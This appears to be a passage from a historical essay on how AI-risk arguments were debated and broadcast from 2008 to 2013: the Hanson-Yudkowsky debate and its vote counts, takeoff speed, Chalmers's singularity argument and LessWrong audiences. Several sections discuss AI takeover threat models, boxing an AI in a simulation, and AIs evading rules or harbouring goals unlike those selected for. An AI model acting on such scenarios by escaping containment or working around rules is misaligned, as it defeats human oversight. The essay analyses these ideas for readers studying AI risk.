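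Hanson also volunteered a case in which he would expect something closer to a local explosion. He thought that human abilities would most likely reach computers through whole-brain emulation, the technology behind mind uploading. An emulation doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person and its owner can copy it. If computing were already cheap when the last part of the technology was ready, the first team could suddenly run a great many copies at high speed. Hanson thought this combination unlikely. A LessWrong commenter went further and argued that if public research brought everyone's AI up to the level of a chimp, a group would only have to take the last step to human level before the others did. That follows if the last step is a single step, but Hanson thought it would be thousands of little ones.

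Near the end, the argument centered on an analogy. Hanson said "intelligence" was a word like "betterness". New York is a better city, but nobody can point to where its betterness is. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function. One can get far ahead in building cars without being ahead in everything. If a single design produces most of what minds do, a secretive team might find it first, but if intelligence is like New York's betterness, there is no such design to find.

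### The vote

The audience voted on paper before and after the debate. Yudkowsky led 45 to 40 at the start, and Hanson led 33 to 32 at the end. Hanson had also debated the economist Bryan Caplan, with similar votes before and after.

| Hanson's opponent | Before (opponent–Hanson) | After (opponent–Hanson) | Opponent's share | Votes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 45–40 | 32–33 | 52.9% → 49.2% | 85 → 65 |
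| Caplan | 42–10 | 25–20 | 80.8% → 55.6% | 52 → 45 |

Hanson wrote that he had "won", and his quotation marks are warranted, because the result could have come about without anyone changing sides. Yudkowsky's votes fell from 45 to 32 and Hanson's from 40 to 33, which is what would happen if 13 of Yudkowsky's supporters and seven of Hanson's had stopped voting. The moderator said that there were many more undecided people than before, and Hanson told them, "You should be undecided."

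The same totals could have arisen in other ways. If everyone who voted at the end had also voted at the start, the net movement between the sides could have been anything from thirteen people switching to Hanson to seven switching to Yudkowsky. In the second case, Yudkowsky lost because twenty of his other supporters became undecided or didn't hand in a second ballot. Finding out which happened would require comparing individual ballots. This was possible in principle, since people had written their names on the first ballot, but the moderator announced only totals and called the count highly unscientific.

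Yudkowsky lost a larger fraction of his voters than Hanson did (29% against 17.5%), but if everyone in the room had been equally likely to drop out, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten.

The two votes were also oddly timed. The first came before Yudkowsky had explained what his institute meant by "singularity", and when he asked who already knew, he saw few hands. The moderator took the second during the questions, before either closing statement.

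The Caplan result is harder to attribute to people dropping out, because Hanson gained ten votes, which must have come from Caplan's side or from people who hadn't voted the first time. A commenter on LessWrong argued that in both debates more people had dropped out than the margin had moved. That is true of Jane Street, where the margin moved by six and the vote count fell by twenty, but not of the Caplan debate, where the margin moved by 27 and the count fell by seven.

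Hanson cautioned that these wins were probably weak evidence about him, since "contrarians usually 'win' such debates". One reason is that random switching favors the side that starts with fewer votes. If a fifth of each side switches at random, a 42–10 split becomes roughly 36–16, which looks like a win for the underdog even though no argument persuaded anyone. A 45–40 split becomes 44–41. This effect could therefore account for part of the swing against Caplan, but hardly any of the swing against Yudkowsky, which was small enough to need no explanation.

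### The same dispute in blog posts

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated the subject on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. The book collects 55 posts, three of them by guests. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whose author was one of the readers, thousands of people followed the exchange.

The disagreement was much easier to identify on stage than in the posts. At Jane Street, a questioner could ask about an object from the future and get a six-word answer. In the posts, Hanson spent much of his effort questioning whether Yudkowsky was entitled to his concepts. He wanted predictions about unfamiliar events to use abstractions that a community of researchers had already tested on familiar ones, which for growth meant using economics. Yudkowsky answered that economists had tested their models only on economies run by human brains, and that this was about to change.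 Both points are reasonable, and they led to weeks of argument about method.

Another questioner got the two to agree that, all else equal, a faster jump from below human ability to far above it would be more likely to happen in one place. Hanson added that "fast" has to mean fast relative to the economy, since a year is a long time if the world economy doubles every month.

Some people found the spoken version more useful even as a statement of Yudkowsky's views. In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, the blogger Chris Hallquist calls Yudkowsky's remarks a really good concise statement of his position. Others thought Hanson had communicated better. One LessWrong commenter found him hugely more effective, and noticed that he usually summarised Yudkowsky's last point before answering it, while Yudkowsky replied directly. The commenter admitted to having been less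 sympathetic to Yudkowsky beforehand.

The debate left out the probabilities both men had given in 2008. Hanson had given a less than 1% chance, and Yudkowsky a more than 10% chance, that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. An audience that hears "a small chance" from one man and "very strong reason to believe" from the other can't tell whether their estimates differ by a factor of two or a thousand.

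The debate also left out most of Yudkowsky's argument about feedback, which I. J. Good's idea depends on. Hanson had opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had meant his tools to help people build better tools, but his team lost most of its funding within a few years and never came close to dominating an industry. Yudkowsky therefore needed to explain why an AI would do better.

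Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a team makes one of its tools 50% better, but that tool accounts for only 5% of the team's performance, the team gets 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the performance, the gain is 25%. Engelbart could speed up typing and editing, but not his researchers' thinking. An AI that improves its own thinking is improving nearly everything it works with.

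In the summary of the dispute that he wrote for the book, Kaj Sotala compared a related argument of Yudkowsky's to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction f of the work becomes n times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

With f at 0.5, the job can never go more than twice as fast, even if n is infinite. At 0.95 the limit is 20 times. The limit disappears only when f reaches 1, so automating the last few per cent of the work matters more than automating the first half. The formula explains why Engelbart's project fizzled and why an AI might not. It also applies to locality, since a project that gets 99% of its progress from the outside world gains only half a per cent from making its own part 50% better.

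The debate also barely touched on what happens to people if Hanson is right. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued that many AIs growing together could still decide to get rid of slow and defenceless humans. Hanson replied that the AIs would need laws and institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would find it hard to exterminate humans while preserving those. At Jane Street this came up only in Yudkowsky's closing statement, when he listed the things they hadn't got to. This was a serious omission for anyone worried about AI risk, because someone could vote against the motion and still think people would be in danger.

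### What they wrote afterwards

In a post four days later, Hanson reduced the dispute to how many big insights into the architecture of thinking remain undiscovered, and how powerful they are. He listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful ones, and answered each. One was that science had been a master trick that made progress possible in many fields at once. Hanson replied that science needed a large enough community but no change to the brain. Another was that people make elementary errors of reasoning in experiments. Hanson thought brains might be trading reliability for speed, and wasn't sure the errors did much harm in real decisions.

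Hanson excluded the speed of silicon and the ability to edit one's own code, arguing that every competing AI team would have them. That is fair if the teams are equally advanced, but a commenter on the post pointed out that the first AI researcher better than any human might produce ten or a hundred times as many insights in a week, even if each is small. At ten times the human rate, a team with a six-month lead would be five years of research ahead by the time its nearest rival started. Hanson's argument therefore depends on leads being short as well as insights being small.

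In June 2012 Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis", in which everybody picks a favourite analogy and refuses to leave it. He said Hanson's was the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson answered in February 2013 that he had never claimed there was one true analogy. He argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over a few million years, but the overall rate had jumped and stayed up only three times. A new factor, such as machines that redesign themselves, was therefore unlikely to cause a fourth jump unless there was some special reason to expect it to. Yudkowsky thought there was such a reason, because no earlier factor had acted directly on the thing doing the inventing.

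Luke Muehlhauser asked Sotala for the summary in spring 2012. It draws on both the posts and the debate and is organized by subject, so it is the easiest introduction to the argument. Sotala reported that Hanson and Yudkowsky never reached agreement.

The book ends with Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi's team to watch it and shut it down. With the same multiplication factor, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if about 0.6% of the neutrons had not come out late. The speed of an intelligence explosion might similarly depend on whether it has to wait for something slow, such as laboratory work or new chips. Yudkowsky asked each side to write down how much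 extra intelligence it expected from putting a given amount of intelligence into self-improvement, so that people could check the answers against history. Such estimates would have improved both the blog exchange and the debate.

Caplan read the free e-book and, in a post on Econlib (2013), sided with Hanson, his old opponent, on the motion. He thought that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places. He doubted that it would come at all, arguing that clever people don't get steadily cleverer, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes level off. His readers replied that clever people can't edit their brains, and that a process can level off far above us. Hanson and Yudkowsky kept arguing, and the LessWrong Wiki lists further posts from 2014 and 2017.

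### Self-reinforcing progress in 2025 and 2026

Part of the loop now exists. Redwood Research reports that AIs can often complete very large programming tasks when the results are easy to check. Programming is a good part of AI research, so f in Amdahl's law is no longer close to zero. But a company would expect to automate easily checked tasks first. The remaining work limits the gain as long as people still have to choose experiments and judge unclear results, or wait for computers to run the experiments. Redwood's forecast for the end of 2028 is about reaching the point where people are no longer part of that limit.

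Yudkowsky's basement scenario looks less plausible than it did in 2011. The leading systems come from large, well-known companies with enormous computing power, and Aaronson observed in September 2026 that there were warnings. Hanson was also right that a capable machine would need a vast amount of content. But today's systems learn that content from human writing, much of it online, through fairly general methods, rather than being given it one fact at a time, as Lenat tried to do. Yudkowsky had told the Jane Street audience that an AI could "just download it from the Internet".

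None of this settles what happens once AI improves itself without people. Scott Alexander's two possibilities, a fizzle and a vertical climb, are still roughly Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions. If self-improvement does go vertical, whether the motion is right depends on how many months the leading company is ahead of the next one at the time, which nobody could have measured in 2011.

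## Interview podcasts, recorded talks and video answers

Six months before the Jane Street debate, Hanson described the future he expected on a podcast. The host found it hard to believe but had no rival theory to defend. Interviews like this one, filmed lectures and answers to readers' questions let a speaker set out a whole argument, which the diavlogs rarely did. Weak steps in the argument were also easier to miss, because nobody present had a reason to look for them.

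### Hanson on EconTalk

The economist Russ Roberts hosted the episode on his podcast, *EconTalk*. The podcast's episode list dates it to 3 January 2011, and it runs for an hour and 37 minutes (EconTalk, 2011). In *Roberts On Robots*, Hanson noted that it was Roberts's longest episode in over two years and took that as a sign of interest.

Hanson used "singularity" to mean a sudden, drastic social change that includes much faster economic growth. He began with the earlier jumps in growth that he would later use against Yudkowsky, then named brain emulation as the most plausible route to the next one. Roberts said it might all sound crazy but that Hanson made it sound plausible. Roberts had two main objections.

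The first was about the brain, which Hanson sees as a big pile of cells sending signals to each other. Scientists know what the parts are made of and how neighbouring parts interact, although they usually can't calculate the large-scale results. A good enough model of the parts and their connections must therefore produce the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs. Roberts called this reductionist and said that, as a religious person, he could imagine something in the brain that nobody can observe.

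Some of Hanson's readers thought he should have been more generous, since philosophers still argue seriously about whether the mind is purely physical. But one pointed out that the forecast doesn't depend on the answer. It requires only machines that produce roughly the right outputs, which engineers might build by combining many specialised programs, without copying a brain. Others brought up the physicist Roger Penrose, who thinks consciousness involves quantum effects, and someone replied that if he's right, engineers will need quantum computers. As in the argument with Pigliucci, doubts about consciousness make little difference to the economic consequences.

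Roberts's second objection was about wages. Hanson argued that if trillions of would-be immigrants were willing to work for a dollar an hour, letting in all who wanted to come would push wages down to a dollar an hour. He expected cheap robots to do the same to wages for any task they could perform. Roberts answered that new workers also raise the pay of people whose work complements theirs, and that there are many complicated secondary effects.

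Roberts's reply is good when machines do some of the work, but it gets weaker as they approach doing all of it. History seems to support him on partial automation. A reader doubted that wages had fallen much when machines replaced muscles around 1900, or when computers took over clerical work in the 1980s. Those machines did only part of what people can do. The rest became more valuable, and workers moved into it. An emulation of a human brain can by definition do any mental work that the original could, so workers would have much less to move into.

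Another reader made a better objection. Adding workers lowers wages only if the things they work with don't grow as fast, and a second Earth orbiting the sun wouldn't make this one poorer. In a simple textbook model, wages depend on capital per worker:

wage ∝ (K / L)^(1/3)

Here K is capital, such as buildings and equipment, and L is the number of workers, including emulations. If L grows a thousandfold and K doesn't grow, wages fall to a tenth of what they were. If K also grows a thousandfold, wages don't fall. Even then, though, somebody can profit by running another emulation as long as an hour of work is worth more than it costs to run one for an hour. With more capital, more emulations get built before wages fall to that cost, but wages still reach it eventually if the cost is low and nothing limits the number of copies. So Hanson seems to have been right on this point, given his assumption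 that the emulations exist and are cheap.

People could still avoid poverty by living on the income from what they own. One reader expected politicians to share out the proceeds, perhaps by making the robots public property like California's beaches. Both depend on the machines continuing to respect human laws and property after they do nearly all the work. Anyone worried about AI risk would want to ask whether they would, but neither of the two main doubts that Hanson attributed to Roberts was about danger.

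A listener who commented at Econlib (2011) wished Hanson had mentioned earlier that the first farmers seem to have been shorter and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. An economy can grow faster while its people get poorer, if the population grows even faster. The first farmers are a good historical parallel to Hanson's forecast for wages, and mentioning them earlier would have made the forecast easier to believe.

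The blog post *The Singularity and economic history* (2011) found nothing particularly new in the interview for people who already knew the subject. The post agreed that emulation was the most plausible near-term route to AI, because evolution has already done so much work on the brain, but warned that this didn't mean it would arrive within 50 years. One of Hanson's readers, like Yudkowsky, thought that machines designed from scratch would beat emulations.

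### Muehlhauser as host and guest

Before he ran the Singularity Institute, Luke Muehlhauser hosted an interview podcast called "Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot" on his website, Common Sense Atheism. *lukeprog's excellent podcast* (2010), a recommendation on a philosophy of religion blog, praised his regular discussions with philosophers in that field. The four philosophers it named, who included Graham Oppy and Wes Morriston, were not known for work on AI.

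By September 2011 the institute had hired Muehlhauser full time. In Anissimov (2011), *Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser*, he said he had studied psychology at university but found that he learned better and faster on his own. He had since worked through many fields of science and philosophy, one at a time, and written dozens of articles for his own site and LessWrong. He described the podcast as interviews with leading philosophers and scientists about their work. Neither his description nor the blogger's mentions AI, so the podcast is better evidence of Muehlhauser's background than of what his listeners learned about AI.

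In January 2012, Muehlhauser was the guest on "Singularity 1 on 1". The institute had hired him a few months earlier, and he was already its executive director. The host, Nikola Danaylov, had interviewed Horgan on the same podcast two years before. According to Danaylov's *Luke Muehlhauser* (2012), the 56-minute conversation covered the institute's mission, human biases, existential risks and the chances of surviving the singularity. Danaylov also raised criticisms, including Muehlhauser's lack of a degree and the claim that the Singularity was a "religion for geeks".

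Muehlhauser had unusual personal experience to draw on in answering the second of these. He was the first-born son of a pastor in northern Minnesota and had moved from evangelical Christianity to atheism. A critic could instead interpret this as replacing one faith with another. Neither interpretation is evidence about whether a machine could improve itself, which was Yudkowsky's answer to Horgan.

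In Danaylov's favourite quotation from the interview, superhuman AI is coming this century and "by default, it will be disastrous for humanity", so listeners should donate or help with particular problems in mathematics, decision theory or cognitive science. "By default" condenses the claims that a machine's goals need not be ours and that its builders have to get them right beforehand. The date is much firmer than anything in Yudkowsky's filmed answers two years earlier. Danaylov's summary leaves out how fast an AI would improve and what a small nonprofit could do with a donation, both of which matter to a listener deciding whether to give.

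Friendly hosts did help in one way, because they tended to repeat what the audience already believed. In September 2009 the hosts of a podcast for scientific skeptics asked Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, how to stop a self-improving AI from deciding that humanity was irrelevant. They assumed his institute wanted something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which constrain what a robot may do. Vassar said it definitely didn't, and that you never constrain such a machine. Yudkowsky's plan was to give the AI the right goals instead, since an AI with the wrong goals will look for ways around a rule.

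### David Chalmers at the Singularity Summit

The Singularity Institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) announced the summit's move to New York, where it would run on 3 and 4 October with two talks by Kurzweil, one of them on critics of the Singularity. The institute also employed Yudkowsky, so featuring Kurzweil as a headliner probably made it harder for people to tell the two men apart.

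Afterwards it put the talks online. Michael Anissimov, who interviewed Muehlhauser two years later, uploaded at least the Chalmers video to Vimeo. The New Atlantis, which had covered the conference at length on its blog, reported that all but a few of the videos were up. It listed Chalmers's talk among the best, along with one by the investor Peter Thiel on the economic case for the Singularity and a discussion with the scientist Stephen Wolfram.

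Chalmers, the philosopher behind the neuron-replacement argument that Pigliucci's readers discussed, took I. J. Good's idea and laid it out as a formal argument:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence.
4. So there will be AI++.

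In the paper that grew out of the talk, AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The paper also adds rough time limits (centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two) and the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops humans or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

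The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. *David Chalmers* (2009), a blog post by someone who heard the talk, found the argument very plausible except for the assumption that AI+ is possible, and suggested that human-level intelligence might be the highest level possible. That would be a strange coincidence, because human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on what a person eats, and there's no obvious reason why the best brain that evolution produced under those limits should also be the best possible mind. Even if it were, a machine would still have the speed advantage that Yudkowsky stressed.

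#### From AI to AI+

Chalmers's own defence of the second premise relied on how people build the first AI. Some methods are extendible, meaning that improving the method gives a more intelligent result. If programmers reach the human level by writing better programs, they can presumably keep improving them. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce superhuman children.

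Emulation has the same problem, because a more accurate copy of a human brain is only more like a human brain. This explains why Chalmers, according to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), rejected emulation as the path to superintelligence, contradicting speakers from that morning. He reportedly thought people would have to evolve AI inside a simulation. He did not object to emulation itself, and the paper uses it to support the first premise. Hanson could reply that emulations don't need to become cleverer to change the world, since their owners can copy them and run them faster.

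#### From AI+ to AI++

The explosion comes from the third premise, which depends on a further assumption that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. The paper calls this a proportionality thesis. If the increase is less than proportionate, the improvements can dwindle, as in Yudkowsky's series when k is below 1.

So the formal version makes the argument easier to check but still needs a value for k, which Yudkowsky couldn't supply. Chalmers did have an answer to people who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. His argument needs only one ability that helps to improve itself, such as skill at designing AI, and some other abilities we care about that rise along with it.

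#### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers's proposal for safety, which attracted the most attention, was to create AI inside a closed simulated world and avoid talking to it or giving it information about us, so that it couldn't learn enough to take over. This scenario led Pigliucci to say that we could just unplug the machines. *The Leakproof Singularity* (2009), a report posted the day after the talk, called these ideas powerful and noted a related one behind them, that our own universe may be a simulation of the same kind.

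A blogger who heard Chalmers repeat the talk at the City University of New York's Graduate Center used this argument in *The Singularity and Simulation* to question whether we live in a simulation. If we do, then we are the AI, and by the second premise, AI should soon lead to AI+. Since we haven't produced any AI+, we have some evidence that we aren't simulated. The point is clever, but the evidence is fairly weak because "soon" allows for decades after the start of AI, and simulated people who can't see the program they run on may have no method to extend.

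The more practical objection, which also applied to Pigliucci's plug, was that people build AI to use what it produces. A LessWrong commenter who made this point about the virtual world also doubted that we could test an AI's values there, because we don't know how to specify the values we want. The commenter thought we might at most notice obviously bad values. In the paper, Chalmers conceded much of the first point. He argued that a completely leakproof singularity would be pointless, because an AI must have some effect on us to be of any interest, and even watching it lets information out. He still thought it sensible to start in a virtual world.

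Yudkowsky recorded his interview for the podcast "The Future And You" on the second day of the Summit. Cobb's topic list includes why creating AI with evolutionary software "might be monumentally dangerous". Chalmers had just recommended evolving AI in his talk. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about this important question, but nobody recorded them arguing about it.

Yudkowsky's reason was probably the one he gave Aaronson the same year, that an evolved mind may not want what it was selected for. Evolving AIs in a simulated world doesn't fix this, because it only selects for AIs that behave well inside the simulation. Chalmers could answer that if AI is going to come from evolution, that evolution should happen in a contained simulation. This makes sense as a precaution, but it isn't a reason to choose evolution as the method.

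Cobb also asked about the chance of successfully making a Friendly AI, but the list doesn't give Yudkowsky's figure. Much of the rest was about human rationality, including what percentage of people count as rational and how listeners could improve. Nothing on the list suggests that Cobb asked why rival builders would wait for a slower, safer method, which was the obvious difficulty with the plan.

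#### From talk to paper

On 9 April 2010, Danaylov (2010) reposted the video in *Philosopher David Chalmers on the Singularity*, with a link to the full paper. Chalmers introduced the paper as a written version of the Summit talk. On 10 May he gave a lecture with the same title in Oxford. Its abstract, in Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010), includes the questions of what strategies would ensure a good outcome, whether the systems that follow a singularity would be conscious, and whether we could be among them. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the paper later that year.

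The paper is also more careful about values than most of the recordings. It contrasts Hume's view, which Yudkowsky shared, with Kant's more hopeful view that a fully rational being would act morally. Horgan's hope that superintelligent beings would be nonviolent depends on something like Kant's view being right. Chalmers presented Kant's view as a condition that people could examine, and didn't suggest relying on it.

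### Questions from LessWrong readers

Yudkowsky answered readers' questions on video without an interviewer. According to *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the organiser proposed the session on 29 October 2009 and opened a thread for questions on 11 November. Readers posted one question per comment so that votes would show which they wanted answered, and the thread grew to more than 650 comments. Yudkowsky skipped some of the top questions and sent the videos eleven days after filming them. The organiser uploaded about a dozen to YouTube before discovering its ten-minute limit, so the fifth answer went on Vimeo.

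About a third of the 30 questions were about AI research. Others were about Yudkowsky's IQ, his parents, his love life and why he liked anime. Many of the readers who had sent questions to the organiser already accepted the basic argument, so hardly anyone asked Yudkowsky to defend it.

#### Why precision came first

One reader asked whether Yudkowsky was working on an actual blueprint or on something like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run in full. He said it was definitely a blueprint, but that the way to one probably led through theories like AIXI. *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A* records him saying, "You start with a precise, impractical AI and go to a precise, practical AI." He didn't think anyone could get there by starting with something imprecise and tidying it up. He said researchers already had plenty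 of data from rough AI programs and from human beings, but lacked the mathematics to understand it.

In a related answer he explained why the standard had to be so high. He imagined an AI going through a billion modifications of itself, one after another, and becoming vastly smarter than its makers without killing them. If each modification has an independent chance p of ruining its goals, the chance of getting through all of them is

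(1 − p)^1,000,000,000

With p at one in a billion, the AI's goals survive about 37% of the time. To raise that to 99%, p has to be about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary testing could not show that a program is that reliable, so Yudkowsky wanted something closer to proof.

The calculation assumes that nobody can undo a mistake. But an AI whose goals are still mostly intact might notice a bad change and reverse it, which would make much higher error rates tolerable. One viewer asked what the institute would fund if it wouldn't pay for rough experimental programs. Another suggested that it publish its theory in journals so that other scientists could judge it before anyone built anything.

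Yudkowsky was wrong about how much computing power AI would need. He said that people expected it to need a country's worth only because they didn't understand the problem and so imagined using something large to solve it. The most capable systems of 2026 did take enormous computing power, and their builders made them by the kind of trial and error that he expected to teach researchers little. He may have been right that it teaches little, since those builders understand their systems much less well than he thought anyone would need to. By his own account that is bad news, because he had said that people without a precise theory were "completely doomed".

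#### When, and who

Another reader asked how soon an unfriendly general AI might arrive, with confidence intervals, and who would build it. Yudkowsky said, "I have no idea." Giving confidence intervals felt to him like making up numbers. Judging by his behavior, he didn't expect to die of unfriendly AI the next day, but he also didn't think that people could safely take until 2050.

He described the chance of an unfriendly AI arriving in any given year as rising at first and later falling, because by then it has probably already arrived. For example, if the yearly danger, assuming the AI hasn't arrived yet, grows linearly from zero, the chance of arrival peaks when there is a 39% probability that it has already happened. So someone can think the danger is growing steadily and still give the 2080s a lower probability than the 2040s.

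He was more willing to predict who would build it. He thought commercial projects were the most likely source, by which he meant startups, hedge funds and people building odd new systems for business. Academic research came next, then the military, then ordinary industry such as car factories. He thought general AI was unlikely to evolve unplanned from narrower programs. His ranking has held up well, since companies build the leading systems.

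A viewer recommended that he talk to Shane Legg, who soon afterwards cofounded the AI company DeepMind. According to the viewer, Legg thought that AI copying the brain's algorithms, without any proof that it was safe, was most likely to arrive around 2028. The question had asked for this kind of estimate.

#### Questions he didn't have to answer

Speaking alone to a camera, Yudkowsky could change a question he didn't like, which Hanson would not have let him do in their debate at Jane Street. One reader asked what he would do if he learned for certain that Hanson was right and he was wrong. Yudkowsky said that Hanson's future meant competing intelligences driving existence down to subsistence level, which is roughly where Hanson's argument about wages leads. He then said he would reinterpret the question as what he would do if his own work on Friendly AI were worse than useless. He answered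 that he would promote human rationality or, failing that, become a programmer who wrote science fiction as a hobby.

The hardest challenge came up only in the written comments where readers were submitting questions. Someone pointed out that eminent scientists, including the AI researcher Eric Horvitz, disagreed with Yudkowsky. He replied that they came from outside his field, that he had no evidence they had made more than a snap judgement, and that he wanted to see their reasons. A commenter answered that Yudkowsky hadn't made his own reasons easy for them to see, because he hadn't put his key arguments in a compact form and submitted them to standard journals, and that he hadn't asked the scientists for their reasons either. Yudkowsky doesn't address this fair criticism in any of the 30 videos.

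### The transcribers

In 2011, while LessWrong readers were discussing whether Muehlhauser should answer questions on film or in text, one of them volunteered to transcribe Yudkowsky's filmed answers. The volunteer planned to spend 30 minutes a day on the work and finished early, with about 16,000 words. They downloaded the files and set up keys to pause and skip back a few seconds. The transcript omits false starts and "um"s, and marks uncertain words with a question mark so that readers could correct them. Readers corrected a couple of names. One grateful reader, who hated watching video, said they would never have known any of this otherwise.

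Around 2013, MIRI's volunteers also transcribed older recordings. The transcript of Yudkowsky and Aaronson's diavlog credits Ethan Dickinson, Daniel Kokotajlo and Rick Schwall, who put it online as a shared document with links to the video and audio. (Kokotajlo is probably the man of that name who later worked at OpenAI and became known for his AI forecasts.) The transcript is more literal than the LessWrong one. For example, it keeps a false start in the opening lines, where Yudkowsky begins to say that he is back, breaks off and introduces himself.

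## Who watched and listened

Some of the audience is easy to find because people commented, voted or typed up transcripts. The 85 ballots in the first vote at the Jane Street debate give a rough count of its audience. For the recordings that went straight online, most of the evidence is indirect and is a better guide to who watched than to how many people did.

### How many people

The New York Sun reported in 2006 that Bloggingheads had 150,000 monthly visitors, but didn't say who had counted them. The site expanded afterwards, gaining an investor, the cable television pioneer Bob Rosencrans, in January 2007 and agreeing that October to share videos with the New York Times. Adweek's *bloggingheads.tv, Times Sign Content-Sharing Agreement* called the site a "cult favorite". Traffic was therefore probably higher by 2008, though it's hard to say by how much.

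A visitor to the site may not have watched any given video. Suppose that 150,000 people came each month, that each watched one diavlog, and that the site published one a day. The average diavlog then had about 5,000 viewers. If each visitor watched four, it had 20,000, and if half the visitors watched none and the rest watched one each, it had 2,500. These illustrative figures suggest an audience in the thousands or low tens of thousands for an ordinary episode. The AI conversations could have had more or fewer viewers.

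For comparison, *how many downloads do geek podcasts get* (Kirtley 2012) cites hearsay that The Nerdist, the most popular geek podcast of 2012, had about 200,000 downloads per episode. Kirtley, a science fiction writer, thought it succeeded mainly because of its host, a former television presenter who could book celebrities. From the number of iTunes reviews, he guessed that two of its spinoffs had 10,000 to 20,000. These figures give a rough idea of the size of large and middling audiences at the time.

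Current view counts are a poor guide to the early audience. They include later views, and somebody who first heard of Yudkowsky in 2023 may have gone back to watch his answers from 2009. They also leave out people who downloaded the audio or watched another copy. A count is useful for estimating reach before 2014 only if somebody recorded it before then.

### What kind of people

Bloggingheads viewers had mostly come for politics. Many already read the speakers' blogs, and Robert Wright told the Sun that such readers were curious about what popular bloggers looked like. The site also had devoted regulars, a private jargon, and mugs and T-shirts for sale. In March 2012 Wright recorded a video conversation with one regular, known on the site as JimM47, who had improved the comments system without pay (Bloggingheads.tv, 2012).

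The founders wanted viewers who disagreed with one another. In an early mission statement, quoted by Bloggingheads.tv, they complained that most blogs had a dominant ideology and commenters who shared it, and said they were proud of the diversity of views on theirs. If they succeeded, the site was a good place to present an unfamiliar argument, because viewers were used to watching an hour of disagreement and few had already picked a side on AI. The New York Times took only selected segments, starting with a debate about religion in sports and politics, so its readers may not have seen any of the discussion of AI.

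The podcasts had more specialised audiences, who were likely to object to different steps of the argument. EconTalk's listeners were used to reasoning about growth and wages, and many of the responses to Hanson's interview were about wages. Atheists and scientific skeptics were more likely than most people to accept that a mind is a physical system, but they were also alert to religious thinking, and many thought the Singularity looked like a religion. Technology enthusiasts who followed Danaylov's or Cobb's podcast, or went to the Singularity Summit, needed little persuading that machines could surpass people. Those who had come because of Kurzweil mainly needed to hear why this might go badly.

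These outlets were aimed at a general audience, not at AI researchers or government officials, who were better placed than most listeners to act on the problem. A few researchers and officials certainly watched, but a speaker who wanted to change how people built AI mostly relied on someone in that general audience to take up the subject later.

### Newcomers under the Lanier video

A comment on Yudkowsky's post announcing his conversation with Lanier is the clearest evidence that a recording brought in somebody new. The commenter, a viewer, wrote that they had come "over from bloggingheads" and were visiting the blog for the first time. They had expected to sympathise with Lanier, but his circular reasoning annoyed them.

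Someone who seems to be the same person asked whether Yudkowsky had considered that energy shortages or a nuclear war might cut off funding for AI research, having already searched the blog's posts on disasters for an answer. After watching the video, they told Yudkowsky to count them among his regular readers and suggested that he talk to Wright next. When somebody pointed them to a paper, they replied that they were still more concerned about designing "a benevolent agrarian revolution" than about the Singularity.

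The viewer who became more sympathetic to AI researchers because Lanier defended himself so badly also seems to have been a Bloggingheads regular. They linked to exact moments in the video and compared Lanier's laughter with that of a guest in another diavlog. They still wanted somebody to defend the claim about timing, because it mattered to them whether AI was ten years away or a few thousand, and they didn't see how anyone could tell.

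Comments like these show that the video affected somebody, but not how large the effect was. Suppose 5,000 people watched. There would be one comment if five of them became regular readers and one in five of those said so, but also if 500 became regular readers and one in 500 said so.

The comments also make Yudkowsky look more successful than he was, because they were posted on his own blog. Bloggingheads viewers who found the subject boring or disliked Yudkowsky had little reason to look for his website. Some critics did comment, but most of them already followed him or Lanier. The comments on Aaronson's blog about his own diavlog with Yudkowsky were much less friendly to Yudkowsky, which suggests that where people commented mattered a good deal. Some of Yudkowsky's readers hadn't watched, including one whose dial-up connection was too slow for an 85-minute video.

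### What the LessWrong surveys found

LessWrong surveyed its readers in 2011 and 2012 and asked how they had found the site. The survey had 1,090 respondents in 2011 and 1,195 in 2012.

| How respondents found LessWrong | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Already there in the *Overcoming Bias* days | 27.7% | 22.4% |
| Link on another blog | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction | 18.0% | 22.1% |
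| A friend | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Search engine | 8.8% | – |
| A class at school | 0.1% | – |

A dash means the published summary gives no figure. Most of the remaining people wrote in their own answer or skipped the question.

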